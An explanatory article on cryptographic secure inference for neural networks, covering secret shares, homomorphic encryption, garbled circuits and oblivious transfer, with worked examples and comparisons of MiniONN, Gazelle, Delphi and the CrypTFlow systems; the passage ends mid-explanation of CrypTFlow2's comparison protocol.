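# Secure neural-network inference on secret shares, layer by layer, and what a cheating participant can learn about the model

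## What should stay hidden, and which tools hide it?

Secure inference is a way to run a neural network when one party owns the network, another owns the input, and neither will show its part to the other. The client holds the input and receives the output. The server holds the model and mainly protects its weights, the numbers set by training. Cryptographers have had general methods for such joint computations since the 1980s. Work on secure inference for neural networks is much more recent, and much of it tries to make those methods fast enough to use.

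The usual example is medical. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, describes a hospital that holds its patients' biomarker measurements and wants risk scores from a diagnostic laboratory whose model is proprietary. If the hospital sends the measurements, the laboratory sees them. In *Crypto-Nets* (2014), an early paper on the problem, regulations forbid a similar hospital to reveal patient files to a cloud service. If the laboratory sends the model instead, the hospital has a copy of what the laboratory sells. Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues observed in *Delphi* (2020) that existing prediction services required one of these two disclosures. The *Delphi* slides, by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, add that a model in the client's hands also leaks information about its private training data. If the laboratory trained the model on its own patients,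 their privacy is at risk too.

Large technology companies have mostly taken a different approach, according to *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025). The client sends encrypted data to an isolated part of the server's processor, which decrypts it and computes on it there. The protection is only as good as the hardware, and Balla names side channels (traces such as timing that let an outsider infer what a chip is doing) as a possible weakness. Secure inference, as the term is used here, relies on cryptography alone.

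### Layers, and what each party may learn

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A linear layer computes weighted sums. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, each output has the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b come from training. A fully connected layer computes each sum over the whole input, while a convolution uses a small window that slides across an image. A non-linear layer computes something that no weighted sum can express. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Others are max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in a window, and softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Nearly all the weights are in the linear layers, but the network also needs the non-linear ones, because without them all its linear layers would be equivalent to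 a single one.

In secure inference, as *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) describes it, a server holds the weights w of a network F and a client holds an input x. The client learns the prediction F(x, w) and nothing about w beyond what it can work out from x and that prediction. The server learns nothing about x. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same guarantee as a function that takes an image and a model and returns a label to the client and nothing to the server.

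The weights are secret, but the architecture usually is not. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, reports that protocols in which the parties exchange messages after each layer naturally reveal the number and types of layers, while protocols that communicate only at the start and the end can keep them secret. Diaa and colleagues also treat the size of every layer as public, along with the mean and standard deviation of the training set.

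### What "learning nothing" means

The two parties exchange many messages to compute the output, and any of them might leak information. Cryptographers therefore use simulation to define what it means for these messages to reveal "nothing."

*Joint Linear and Nonlinear Computation across Functions for Efficient Privacy-Preserving Neural Network* (2022) defines a party's view of a protocol run as its own input, the random numbers it drew and the messages it received. The protocol is secure against that party if some efficient program, called the simulator, can use the party's input and output alone to produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. If the hospital could have written the whole exchange itself, knowing only its own measurements and the final score, then it cannot have learned anything more from the exchange.

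*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies what each side's simulator receives. The client's simulator receives the output and public information, such as the network's architecture and the public encryption keys. The server's simulator receives only the public information, because the server is not supposed to get the output.

A protocol can easily fail this test, as the mixture-of-experts networks that Shen and colleagues study show. Such a network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of the client's text through only a few of them. Suppose the text stays encrypted throughout, but the server saves work by multiplying it only by the weights of the chosen experts. The server then knows which experts were chosen, and that depends on the text. No simulator could reproduce this choice without the client's input, so the protocol leaks even though nobody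 has decrypted anything. Running every expert and hiding the choice afterwards would be safe but would save no work. Shen and colleagues instead have the server select the experts' weights under encryption.

The definition deliberately does not limit what the output itself reveals. The simulator also has the score, so it may reveal anything about the model that the score does. Narasimhan's hospital can work out a plain weighted-sum model with four biomarkers from five well-chosen queries, and the encryption does not prevent this. It therefore matters whether the client receives the scores, which are the numbers from the last linear layer, or only the label, which is the name of the highest-scoring class.

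### Who might break the rules

A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but keeps every message and tries to learn from it. A malicious party may do anything, such as send false values, skip steps, or run different software.

To cover malicious parties, the definition also needs an ideal version of the computation, in which both parties hand their inputs to a trusted go-between, who returns the output to the client. A malicious client in that version can only lie about its input or walk away, since there are no intermediate steps to interfere with. A protocol with malicious security must limit a cheating client to those same options in the real world. This requirement is much stronger than the semi-honest one and takes more resources to meet. Mann and colleagues report that the three-server system Falcon, which has a version for each setting, runs significantly slower in its malicious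 version.

In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues proposed a setting in between, client-malicious security, in which the client may cheat in any way and the server is semi-honest. They argued that there is only one server but many clients, which have different incentives and can behave arbitrarily. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add in the slides for the work that clients can easily remain anonymous. Xu, Han and colleagues, who use the same setting in *SIMC 2.0* (2022), add that a reputable organisation usually maintains the server, whereas nobody can assume that thousands of arbitrary clients will all follow the rules. Mann and colleagues point out that clients are also less regulated and less well protected than service providers, so an attacker is fairly likely to pose as a client or take over an honest one.

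This seems right as a judgement about likelihood, at least for a company with a reputation to protect. But it leaves the client exposed if the server is dishonest. *Fusion* (2022) studies the reverse case, in which the client is honest and a malicious server may secretly use a low-quality model while claiming to use a good one. A hospital would care about that at least as much as the laboratory cares about its weights, and a client-malicious protocol doesn't protect against it.

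Much of the field still assumes that both sides are semi-honest, even though Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a client that breaks the rules of such a protocol can recover the weights. SecMoE (2026) and *Gecko* (2026) both make this assumption, and *Gecko* cites its use in earlier work on private inference as the reason.

### Shares and fixed-point numbers

The basic way to hide a number between two parties is to split it into shares. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the modulus is 100 and the secret is 7. One party draws a random number between 0 and 99, called the mask. If it draws 85, it subtracts that from 7 to get −78, which wraps around to 22. One party keeps 85 and the other keeps 22. The two shares add up to 107, which wraps around to 7.

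Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. Every mask was equally likely, so the second party would have received 22 just as often if the secret had been 40 or 93. A simulator can therefore imitate a share, without access to the real one, by drawing a number at random. Real systems use larger moduli. Rathee and colleagues typically work modulo 2³² and switch to a prime modulus where their encryption scheme requires one.

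Shares suit linear layers because the parties can add them and multiply them by known constants without communicating. To triple the secret, each party triples its own share, so 85 becomes 255, or 55 after wrapping, and 22 becomes 66. The sum is 121, which wraps to 21. Multiplying two secret numbers takes some communication and some prepared random values. Comparisons are harder still, and ReLU requires one to check whether the secret is positive. By convention, the upper half of the range stands for negative numbers, so modulo 100 the value 93 means −7. But the shares 85 and 22 lie in different halves, and neither party can tell the secret's sign from its own share.

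These tools work only on whole numbers, but weights and inputs are rarely whole. Fixed-point encoding solves this by multiplying every value by a fixed power of two and rounding. With a scale of 2⁸ = 256, the number 0.75 becomes 192 and 1.5 becomes 384. Their sum, 576, is the correct encoding of 2.25. Their product, 73,728, includes the scale twice, so it must be divided by 256 to get 288, the encoding of 1.125. Each multiplication therefore requires a division, or the numbers would soon outgrow the modulus.

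That division is awkward when the product exists only as shares. Diaa and colleagues use a quick method in which each party rescales its own share and sends nothing. The result is occasionally wrong because the two shares may have wrapped around the modulus. The chance of this is the size of the number divided by the modulus, which for the product above is about one in 58,000 with a modulus of 2³² and one in 250 trillion with 2⁶⁴. A large network may rescale millions of values for a single image, so only the first rate would be a nuisance. Rathee and colleagues object to such shortcuts on principle, since errors can build up from layer to layer. Their division protocol requires extra messages, but it is exact and its results match an ordinary fixed-point computation bit for bit.

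### Encryption, transfer and circuits

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The protocols discussed here need only a limited version, in which the server can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows. That is enough for a linear layer. The client encrypts its values, the server applies its weights, and only the client, which has the key, can decrypt the result. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows with every operation and ruins the result if it grows too large. The encrypted result must also not reveal how the server computed it, even to the holder of the key. Xu and colleagues call this function privacy. Without it, the client might learn something about the weights from the encrypted result.

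Oblivious transfer is a small protocol in which a sender holds two messages and a receiver gets the one it chooses. The receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose. Each transfer done from scratch takes a fairly large amount of work, but the parties can extend a small number of transfers into a very large number with little extra work.

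A garbled circuit is an encrypted Boolean circuit that one party, the garbler, prepares and another, the evaluator, runs without seeing the values inside. The garbler assigns each wire two random strings called labels, typically 128 bits long, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then encrypts each logic gate's table so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the matching output label. The evaluator needs one label for each input bit. The garbler sends the labels for its own bits directly, and the evaluator gets the labels for its bits by oblivious transfer, which hides those bits from the garbler. The evaluator then works through the circuit gate by gate, holding one label per wire without knowing which bit it stands for. It cannot feasibly guess the other label, so it cannot pass off a false output as the circuit's own.

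Garbled circuits can compute any function, including comparisons, but they require a lot of communication. According to Balla, a linear layer with N inputs and N outputs needs communication proportional to N² times the label length with garbled circuits, compared with N for homomorphic encryption. The difference is very large with a thousand inputs, which is why many protocols use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and garbled circuits, or methods based on oblivious transfer, for the non-linear ones.

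## How is a network evaluated layer by layer on shares?

The best-known two-party protocols compute a network's layers in order and keep every value between the input and the output split into shares. In CrypTFlow2, Rathee and colleagues have both parties start each layer with shares of its input and end it with shares of its output, using the same modulus. Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi and several other protocols in the same way. A rule like this, which holds before and after every step, is an invariant.

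### Joining layers together

Because of the invariant, designers can write the protocol for one layer without considering the others. A ReLU protocol takes shares of a list of numbers and returns shares of the same list with zeros in place of the negative numbers. It works the same way whether the numbers came from a convolution or a fully connected layer. Designers need only one protocol for each type of layer, and they can combine these protocols in any order to evaluate any network made of those layer types.

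Layer-by-layer evaluation also works for networks that are not a simple chain. Many image networks have skip connections, which add the output of an early layer to the output of a later one. To compute this sum, each party adds its own shares of the two outputs without sending a message. To average the numbers in a window, the parties also add their shares locally, then run a division protocol.

Max-pooling takes more work. To find the larger of a and b, the parties subtract their shares of b from their shares of a and run a protocol that gives them shares of the difference's sign. They then use those shares to select a or b. In CrypTFlow2, a window of d numbers takes d − 1 of these comparisons, one after another. If the client should receive only a label, the parties run the same comparisons on the scores and keep track of the position of the highest score.

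Each layer must also leave its shares in the form that the next layer uses. For example, 62 and 40 sum to 102, so they are shares of 5 modulo 97 but shares of 2 modulo 100. Some steps produce a different kind of share. A comparison yields a single bit, which the parties hold as shares modulo 2 and must convert before they can combine it with ordinary values. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system for the transformer networks behind language models, treats the conversion between encrypted values and shares as a separate component with its own security proof.

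### One cycle, worked modulo 97

A small network is enough to show the whole procedure. It has two inputs, a linear layer with two outputs, a ReLU and a final linear layer with one output. The first layer's weights are (3, −1) for one output and (−2, 1) for the other. The last layer's weights are (2, 5), and neither linear layer adds a constant. The client's input is (2, 1).

Without any cryptography, the first layer gives 3×2 − 1×1 = 5 and −2×2 + 1×1 = −3. ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the last layer gives 2×5 + 5×0 = 10. The parties have to compute 10 without the server seeing the input, the client seeing the weights, or either of them seeing the values in between. They work modulo 97, with 49 to 96 standing for negative values, so −3 becomes 94.

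**The linear step.** At the start, the client's share is the input, (2, 1), and the server's share is (0, 0). This is harmless because the client already knows its input. But only the server knows the weights, so the client cannot multiply its share by them.

Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem. The client encrypts its share and sends it to the server. The server adds its own share to the encrypted one, which gives an encryption of the full value, and then applies the weights. It now has encryptions of 5 and 94, which it cannot decrypt.

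The server must not send the encrypted sums back as they are, because a client that could decrypt the first layer's output would quickly learn the weights. For example, the input (1, 0) would return (3, −2), the first input's weights in the two sums, and the input (0, 1) would return the other two weights. The server therefore draws two random masks, 40 and 60, and subtracts them under encryption. The client decrypts the results and gets 5 − 40 = −35, which wraps around to 62, and 94 − 60 = 34. The server keeps (40, 60) as its share.

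Suppose the client holds c and the server holds s, so the layer's input is x = c + s. The client sends Enc(c), an encryption of c. The server computes Enc(W(c + s) + b − r), where W and b are the layer's weights and constants and r is a new random mask. The client decrypts this to get y − r, and the server keeps r. These two values are shares of the output y = Wx + b.

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes the step in this form, and *OptiPrime* (2026) still uses it, on a server with a hardware accelerator. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) adds the mask instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference as long as the server uses the negative of the mask as its share. *Delphi* (Mishra and colleagues) produces the same kind of shares but does the encrypted work before the client's input is known.

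**The ReLU step.** Since neither share shows the sign of the hidden value, the parties run a two-party protocol. The client puts in its share. The server puts in its own share and a fresh mask for the result, and its new masks are 17 and 80. For each value, the protocol carries out a short calculation that neither party can observe:

1. Add the two shares and wrap around if necessary. The sums are 62 + 40 = 102, which becomes 5, and 34 + 60 = 94.
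2. Replace the value with zero if it lies in the upper half of the range. The 5 stays and the 94 becomes 0.
3. Subtract the new mask. This gives 5 − 17 = −12, which wraps around to 85, and 0 − 80 = −80, which wraps around to 17.

The client receives (85, 17) and the server keeps (17, 80). Juvekar and colleagues put the whole calculation into a garbled circuit, while Rathee and colleagues build it from oblivious transfers. In both cases the client doesn't find out which values were negative.

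The server has to use new masks each time. If it used 40 and 60 again, the client would hold (62, 34) before the ReLU and (62, 37) after it. The client could then infer that the first hidden value was not negative, because its share had not changed, and that the second had been −3, because its share had risen by 3.

In the last layer, the client encrypts (85, 17) and sends it to the server. The server adds (17, 80) to get encryptions of 5 and 0, which puts the parties in the same position as at the start of the first layer. The server applies the weights (2, 5), which gives an encryption of 10, and subtracts a new mask, say 50. The client decrypts −40, which wraps around to 57. Since no layers are left, the server sends its share, 50, to the client, which adds it to 57 to get 107, or 10 after wrapping.

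| Point in the run | Client's share | Server's share | Sum | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After the first linear layer | (62, 34) | (40, 60) | (102, 94) | (5, −3) |
| After ReLU | (85, 17) | (17, 80) | (102, 97) | (5, 0) |
| After the last linear layer | 57 | 50 | 107 | 10 |

A deeper network repeats the linear and ReLU steps. Networks with fractional weights also need the fixed-point division after each linear layer. Rathee and colleagues sometimes postpone this division until after the ReLU, when no values are negative, so the division protocol can skip a comparison.

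Transformers are a partial exception to the linear step, because their attention layers multiply two hidden values that both depend on the client's input. Zhu and colleagues handle this with an encryption scheme that supports multiplying two encrypted numbers. Otherwise the cycle is the same. Only the client has the decryption key, and every value it decrypts to turn into shares is masked.

Juvekar and colleagues point out that the client's fresh encryption at the start of each linear step also clears all the noise that earlier layers left in the encrypted numbers. The encryption scheme therefore only has to handle the noise from one linear layer at a time, however deep the network is. The paper compares Gazelle with CryptoNets, a 2016 system that kept the data encrypted throughout and had to replace ReLU with squaring. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, CryptoNets took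 297.5 seconds to return an answer and Gazelle took 0.03 seconds.

### Why semi-honest security carries over to the whole network

Each layer's protocol has its own security proof, but it is not obvious that a chain of them is also secure, because the client could combine what it sees in different layers. Rathee and colleagues address this in one sentence by appealing to a standard result called sequential composition.

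In the first part of the proof, we assume a trusted party computes every layer. The parties send it their shares, and it adds them, applies the layer, splits the result with a fresh mask and returns one share to each party. Lindell (2017) calls this setup a hybrid model in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on proofs of this kind.

In the small network, the client would then see only its own input, five random numbers and the server's last share. A simulator given the input (2, 1) and the output 10 can fake all of this. It draws two random numbers for the first layer, two for the ReLU and one for the last layer. If the number for the last layer is 31, the simulator sets the server's final message to 76, because 31 + 76 = 107 wraps around to 10. The server's view is even easier to fake, since it contains only the model and random masks.

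The second part removes the go-between. Zhu and colleagues do this for EncFormer by treating an inference as a sequence of K components, each with its own simulator. They start with the record of a real run and replace each component's messages in turn with simulated ones, until the whole record is simulated. Any efficient test has at most a negligible advantage in detecting a single replacement, and the K advantages add up to a negligible total, so the real and simulated runs are indistinguishable.

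*Invoking Semi-Honest 2PC Simulators* (Smith, 2025) works through a single replacement of one component's real messages with simulated ones. Suppose a test could detect the replacement. An attacker could then generate the rest of the run, insert a record of that component that might be real or simulated, and use the test to tell which it was. This would break the component's security, contradicting its proof. The argument also works for a component in the middle of a run, whose inputs depend on earlier messages, because the attacker can generate those messages first and then request a record of the component on the resulting inputs.

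The simulated pieces must also be consistent with each other. Lindell explains that when a function has random outputs, as a layer that returns fresh shares does, a simulated view must look right together with both parties' outputs, not just on its own. In the small network, a simulated view of the ReLU step must end with the same (85, 17) that the client encrypts for the next layer, and those numbers must still add up correctly with the server's (17, 80).

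All of this assumes that both parties follow the instructions. Lindell warns that a semi-honest protocol may fail completely if a party deviates in any way, even by choosing its random numbers non-randomly.

### Rounds, and the shares in the client's hands

The parties cannot start a layer until they have shares of the previous layer's output, so the number of rounds of messages grows with the depth of the network. Width affects the number of rounds much less, because the parties can process all the ReLUs in a layer at the same time. Ordinary cloud inference takes one round, in which the client sends one message and receives one answer. According to *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a fully encrypted computation also needs only one round, but the layered design it proposes needs one for each block of linear layers.

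The number of rounds per layer depends on the ReLU protocol. Rathee and colleagues calculate that a garbled circuit for a 32-bit prime modulus takes 2 rounds and 72,960 bits of communication per ReLU. Their own protocol takes 9 rounds but only 5,288 bits.

A rough calculation suggests that this is a good trade for a large network. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 49 ReLU layers and needs slightly longer numbers, for which their formula gives about 10 rounds per layer, or 490 in total. They tested it between western Europe and the eastern United States, where a message and its reply took 80 milliseconds. If each round takes one crossing, or 40 milliseconds, the parties spend about 20 seconds waiting for ReLU messages. The whole inference took 936 seconds with homomorphic encryption for the linear layers, so most of the time went on computing and transferring data.

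The layered structure also affects security, because the client handles shares of the hidden data on both sides of every ReLU layer. It decrypts a share of the layer's input and enters it into the ReLU protocol, then receives a share of the output and encrypts it for the next linear layer. In the small network, an honest client enters the 62 it has just decrypted, but the semi-honest version of the protocol does not stop a dishonest client from entering a different number.

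The server cannot check the client's share, because it has only its own mask, 40. To know that the share should be 62, it would also need the hidden value, 5, which the protocol is designed to keep from it. If the client enters 63 instead, the parties compute the ReLU of 6, and every later pair of shares still adds up to a valid number. The client can also alter its share after the ReLU, since the server cannot tell an encryption of 86 from an encryption of 85. Chen and Fan note that the protocol's own security prevents the server from detecting the change. A cheating client can use such changes to recover the weights.

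The server could alter its shares too, but the client-malicious setting assumes that it doesn't.

Replacing each layer's protocol with one that is secure against malicious parties would not be enough. Lindell's composition theorem has a version for malicious parties, but its imaginary go-between keeps no memory from one call to the next. When the client submits its share for the ReLU, the go-between has no record of the share that came out of the linear layer, so it accepts 63 just as it would accept 62. Each layer would be computed correctly, but the client could still change the input between layers. A secure protocol therefore also needs a link between the layers, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues describe in the slides for Muse as a way to commit the client to the state it received.

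## How do MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow carry out each step?

The best-known systems differ in the tools they use for each type of layer and in when they do the work. Several split an inference into a preprocessing phase, which runs before the client has an input, and an online phase, which starts once the client has one. Papers often report the online time separately because the client waits only during that phase. A figure that leaves out preprocessing can make a system look much faster than it is.

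### MiniONN: preparing the multiplications

Some early systems could only run networks with special non-linear functions, so a company with a trained model had to train another one. In 2017, *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues) introduced MiniONN, which was designed to convert an existing network without any change to its training.

MiniONN does part of the work for the linear layers in preprocessing, because the server knows its weights long before any client has an input. For each linear layer, the client draws a random vector r. The server encrypts its weights under its own key and sends them to the client, which multiplies them by r under encryption, subtracts a mask and sends the result back. After the server decrypts it, the two parties hold shares of the product of the weights and r. The server has to send its encrypted weights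 only once, but the client needs a new r for every inference.

When the client has an input x, it sends the server x − r. The server multiplies this by its weights in unencrypted arithmetic, and the shares prepared earlier supply the missing product of the weights and r. An online linear layer therefore takes the server about as much work as it would without privacy protection.

The encrypted part of preprocessing takes much less computation if the parties pack many numbers into one ciphertext (an encrypted message), because a single operation then acts on all of them. For a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, Liu and colleagues calculated that SecureML, another system from 2017, needed 100,352 encrypted multiplications. MiniONN packed 4,096 numbers into each ciphertext and needed 25.

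Garbled circuits compute ReLU, max-pooling and the fixed-point division. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, take too much computation to evaluate exactly, so MiniONN approximates them with straight-line pieces. On a small language model, an approximation with more than 12 pieces raised the prediction error only from 4.74 to 4.76. SecureML's substitute for the sigmoid made the error on the same model grow without limit.

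MiniONN was quick on small networks, taking 1.28 seconds in total on a handwritten-digit network that took CryptoNets 297.5 seconds. But a larger network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, took 472 seconds of preprocessing and 72 seconds online, and the parties exchanged more than 9 gigabytes to classify one image. Liu and colleagues themselves called this too expensive.

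The ReLUs accounted for most of the online overhead. The CIFAR-10 network has 173,056 ReLUs across seven layers, and each one needs its own garbled circuit. Liu and colleagues tested how much time narrowing a digit-recognition network would save. With a quarter of the ReLUs, its online time fell from about 5.7 seconds to 1.5, while its accuracy fell from 99.31% to 98.42%.

### Gazelle: faster arithmetic under encryption

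Gazelle (2018) computes its linear layers under encryption in the online phase, as in the example modulo 97. Juvekar and colleagues made this practical by reorganising the arithmetic around how long each operation on packed ciphertexts takes. Each of Gazelle's packed ciphertexts holds 2,048 numbers in separate slots. Adding two ciphertexts took 5 microseconds, multiplying one by known numbers took 10, and moving the numbers to different slots, called a rotation, took 268.

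A weighted sum needs rotations because its terms start out in different slots. In the small network, the weights are (3, −1) and (−2, 1) and the input is (2, 1). The obvious method takes one row of weights at a time. Multiplying the first row by the input gives (6, −1), and the server rotates a copy of this by one slot and adds it to the original to get 5. It must do the same for the second row, and each output ends up in a separate ciphertext.

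A method by Halevi and Shoup uses the diagonals of the weight matrix instead. Here the diagonals are (3, 1) and (−1, −2). The server multiplies the first by the input (2, 1), which gives (6, 1). It multiplies the second by the rotated input (1, 2), which gives (−1, −4). The sum, (5, −3), is the whole output in one ciphertext, and computing it takes only one rotation.

Gazelle combined the row and diagonal methods for layers with fewer outputs than inputs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, the row method needed 1,280 rotations and 880 milliseconds, the diagonal method needed 1,023 rotations and 192 milliseconds, and the combined method needed 67 rotations and 16 milliseconds.

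Gazelle's garbled circuits for ReLU and max-pooling depend on the network's architecture, not the client's input, so the server can garble them in preprocessing. The client obtains its wire labels and evaluates the circuits online. For 10,000 ReLUs, preprocessing took 551 milliseconds and 54.3 megabytes of communication, and the online phase took 136 milliseconds and 16.8 megabytes.

On MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, Gazelle reduced the online time from 72 seconds to 3.6 and the online communication from 6.2 gigabytes to 0.3. *NASS* (2020), which uses Gazelle to search for network designs that suit secure inference, reports more than 500 seconds for MiniONN and less than 13 for Gazelle. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones, which leave out preprocessing for both systems. With preprocessing, MiniONN takes 544 seconds.

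Gazelle's faster linear algebra probably accounts for little of the online improvement, since MiniONN's online linear layers already used ordinary arithmetic. Most of the improvement must come from the ReLUs. Gazelle moved the garbling into preprocessing and used 20-bit numbers, which need smaller circuits than MiniONN's 37-bit numbers. The faster linear algebra matters more for the total time, because MiniONN spent 472 seconds on preprocessing.

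### Delphi: ordinary arithmetic online

Delphi (2020) combines the two approaches. Like MiniONN, it prepares products with random vectors so that the online linear layers need only ordinary arithmetic. Like Gazelle, it has the server do the encrypted calculation on packed ciphertexts from the client. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the preprocessing has three steps:

1. The client draws a random vector r and sends its encryption, Enc(r), to the server.
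2. The server draws a random mask s and computes Enc(Wr − s), which it sends back.
3. The client decrypts this and stores Wr − s. The server stores s.

Once the client has an input x, it sends x − r to the server. The server computes W(x − r) + b + s as its share of the output. The client's share is the Wr − s it already has. The two shares add up to

W(x − r) + b + s + Wr − s = Wx + b,

which is the correct output. The client does no work for the linear layer after sending its masked input, and nobody encrypts anything online.

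Suppose the client in the small network from before draws r = (30, 50). Multiplying r by the first layer's weights gives (40, −10), which is (40, 87) modulo 97. The server draws s = (25, 70) and subtracts it under encryption, so the client decrypts and stores (15, 17). All of this happens before the client has its input.

The input turns out to be (2, 1). The client sends (2 − 30, 1 − 50), which wraps around to (69, 48). The server applies its weights and adds s:

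- 3×69 − 48 + 25 = 184, which wraps around to 87
- −2×69 + 48 + 70 = −20, which wraps around to 77

The client's shares are now (15, 17) and the server's are (87, 77). They add up to 102 and 94, which represent the correct values, 5 and −3.

After the ReLU step, the server must hold the next layer's input in the same masked form. The client has already drawn a random vector for that layer, say r′ = (12, 40). A garbled circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU to get (5, 0), and subtracts r′. The client evaluates the circuit and sends the result, (90, 57) after wrapping, to the server, which can apply its next weights, (2, 5), directly. If the server's mask for this layer is 9, the client has already stored 2×12 + 5×40 − 9 = 215, or 21 after wrapping. The server computes 2×90 + 5×57 + 9 = 474, or 86 after wrapping. The shares 21 and 86 add up to 107, which wraps to the correct score, 10.

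This arrangement also moves more of the garbled-circuit work out of the online phase. The client has both of its circuit inputs, its stored share and r′, before it has x, so it can receive the circuits and obtain the labels for those inputs during preprocessing. Online, the server only sends the labels for its own share, and the client evaluates the circuit.

Each inference needs fresh preprocessing, because a garbled circuit is safe to use only once and the client needs new random vectors each time, for the same reason that the server needed new masks in the earlier example. The client also has to store the circuits until it uses them. At Gazelle's rate of 5.43 megabytes for 1,000 ReLUs, the circuits for MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network would take up about 940 megabytes per image. Preprocessing helps a clinic that sends a few images a day much more than one that sends them continuously and has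 no idle time to prepare.

### Delphi: replacing some ReLUs with squares

Once the linear layers need little online computation and communication, ReLUs account for most of what remains. Delphi reduces this by replacing some ReLUs with quadratic functions, whose highest power is x². The parties can compute these directly on shares, without a garbled circuit.

Suppose the parties hold shares of x. In preprocessing they also prepared shares of a random number a and of its square, a². Online, each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the result to the other, so both learn d = x − a. This reveals nothing about x because a is random. They then use the identity

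x² = a² + 2da + d².

Both parties know d, so each can multiply its share of a by 2d and add its share of a². One of them also adds d². They now hold shares of x², and each has sent one number. This is a special case of Donald Beaver's 1991 technique for multiplying any two shared numbers.

Squaring can require much less communication than ReLU. In Gazelle's benchmarks, 2,048 squares took 0.093 megabytes, or about 45 bytes each, while garbled circuits took about 7,100 bytes per ReLU over both phases, more than 150 times as much.

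However, a quadratic function resembles ReLU only over a limited range. For an input of 10, ReLU returns 10 and a plain square returns 100. If the next layers also square their inputs, the values can soon become enormous. This makes the network hard to train, and the values can exceed the fixed-point range.

Delphi therefore keeps some ReLUs and uses a planner to choose which ones to replace. The planner trains networks with different combinations of the two functions to find one that is accurate enough with as few ReLUs as possible. The server's owner runs this search only once, before offering the service, but it requires retraining the network, which MiniONN was designed to avoid.

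Mishra and colleagues reported that the prepared linear layers and the planner together made predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system, Gazelle. The gain is in online time, and part of it comes from running a modified network. Rathee and colleagues said such modifications cause significant losses of accuracy. Muse and *SIMC* (2022), which protect the server against malicious clients, both build on Delphi's cryptographic design.

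### CrypTFlow: a compiler and a third party

The earlier systems handled networks for small images, and developers needed to know some cryptography to use them. *CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems. It is mainly a compiler that translates a network written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, into a program that runs under a secure protocol. The compiler also converts the weights to fixed-point numbers, and the converted networks were as accurate as the originals.

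Porthos, the protocol that came with the compiler, involves three parties and assumes that all of them are semi-honest. Two hold shares of the input and the weights, and the third supplies random numbers and helps with comparisons.

The helper makes multiplication cheap. To multiply a hidden input x by a hidden weight w, the two main parties need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, ab. Two parties on their own would have to produce these with homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer. In Porthos the helper simply draws a and b, multiplies them and hands out the shares. The main parties then reveal d = x − a and e = w − b to each other, and compute shares of

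xw = de + db + ea + ab.

To test a number's sign for ReLU, the main parties produce a list of scrambled values, one of which may be zero. The helper checks whether the list contains a zero and returns shares of the answer. It doesn't learn the sign, because the main parties have secretly agreed on a random bit that decides whether a zero means yes or no.

With Porthos, CrypTFlow ran ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in about 30 seconds. Both are large networks for classifying ImageNet photographs, which are typically 224 by 224 pixels and fall into a thousand classes. Earlier work had been limited to digits and other tiny images. Another CrypTFlow component, Aramis, uses secure hardware to protect against malicious parties.

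The speed depends on trusting the helper to keep its random numbers secret. If the helper told the server a, the server could add a to d and recover the client's input. A hospital and a laboratory would have to find a third organisation that each trusts not to collude with the other. CrypTFlow2, published later the same year by a team that included all six CrypTFlow authors, calls this assumption "untenable".

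### CrypTFlow2: comparisons without garbled circuits

CrypTFlow2 (2020) is a different protocol for two semi-honest parties, with no helper. It computes ReLU from oblivious transfers, first turning the test of a number's sign into a comparison between one number the client knows and one the server knows.

For example, with a modulus of 256, every number has eight binary digits, and the first digit is 1 for negative numbers. Suppose the hidden value is −3, stored as 253, and the client's share is 200 and the server's is 53. The first digit of 200 is 1, with remainder 72, and the first digit of 53 is 0, with remainder 53. The first digit of the sum depends on those two digits and on whether the remainders carry over, which they do if they add up to at least 128. This happens exactly when the client's 127 − 72 = 55 is less than the server's 53. Since 55 is not less than 53, nothing carries over.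 The first digit of the sum is therefore 1 + 0 = 1, and the hidden value is negative.

The parties must compare 55 and 53 without revealing either. They first split each number into blocks of four binary digits, so 55 becomes 3 and 7 (3×16 + 7 = 55) and 53 becomes 3 and 5. Then 55 is less than 53 only if 3 is less than 3, or if the first blocks are equal and 7 is less than 5.

Each block has only 16 possible values, so the client can prepare an answer for every one. For the second block, it makes a table whose entries state whether 7 is less than 0, less than 1, and so on up to 15. It then draws a random bit and, if the bit is 1, flips every answer in the table. The server obtains entry 5 through an oblivious transfer with 16 messages instead of two, so the client doesn't learn which entry the server took. The server can't work out the answer from this entry alone, because it doesn't know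 whether the client flipped the table. The server's entry and the client's random bit are shares, modulo 2, of the answer to whether 7 is less than 5.

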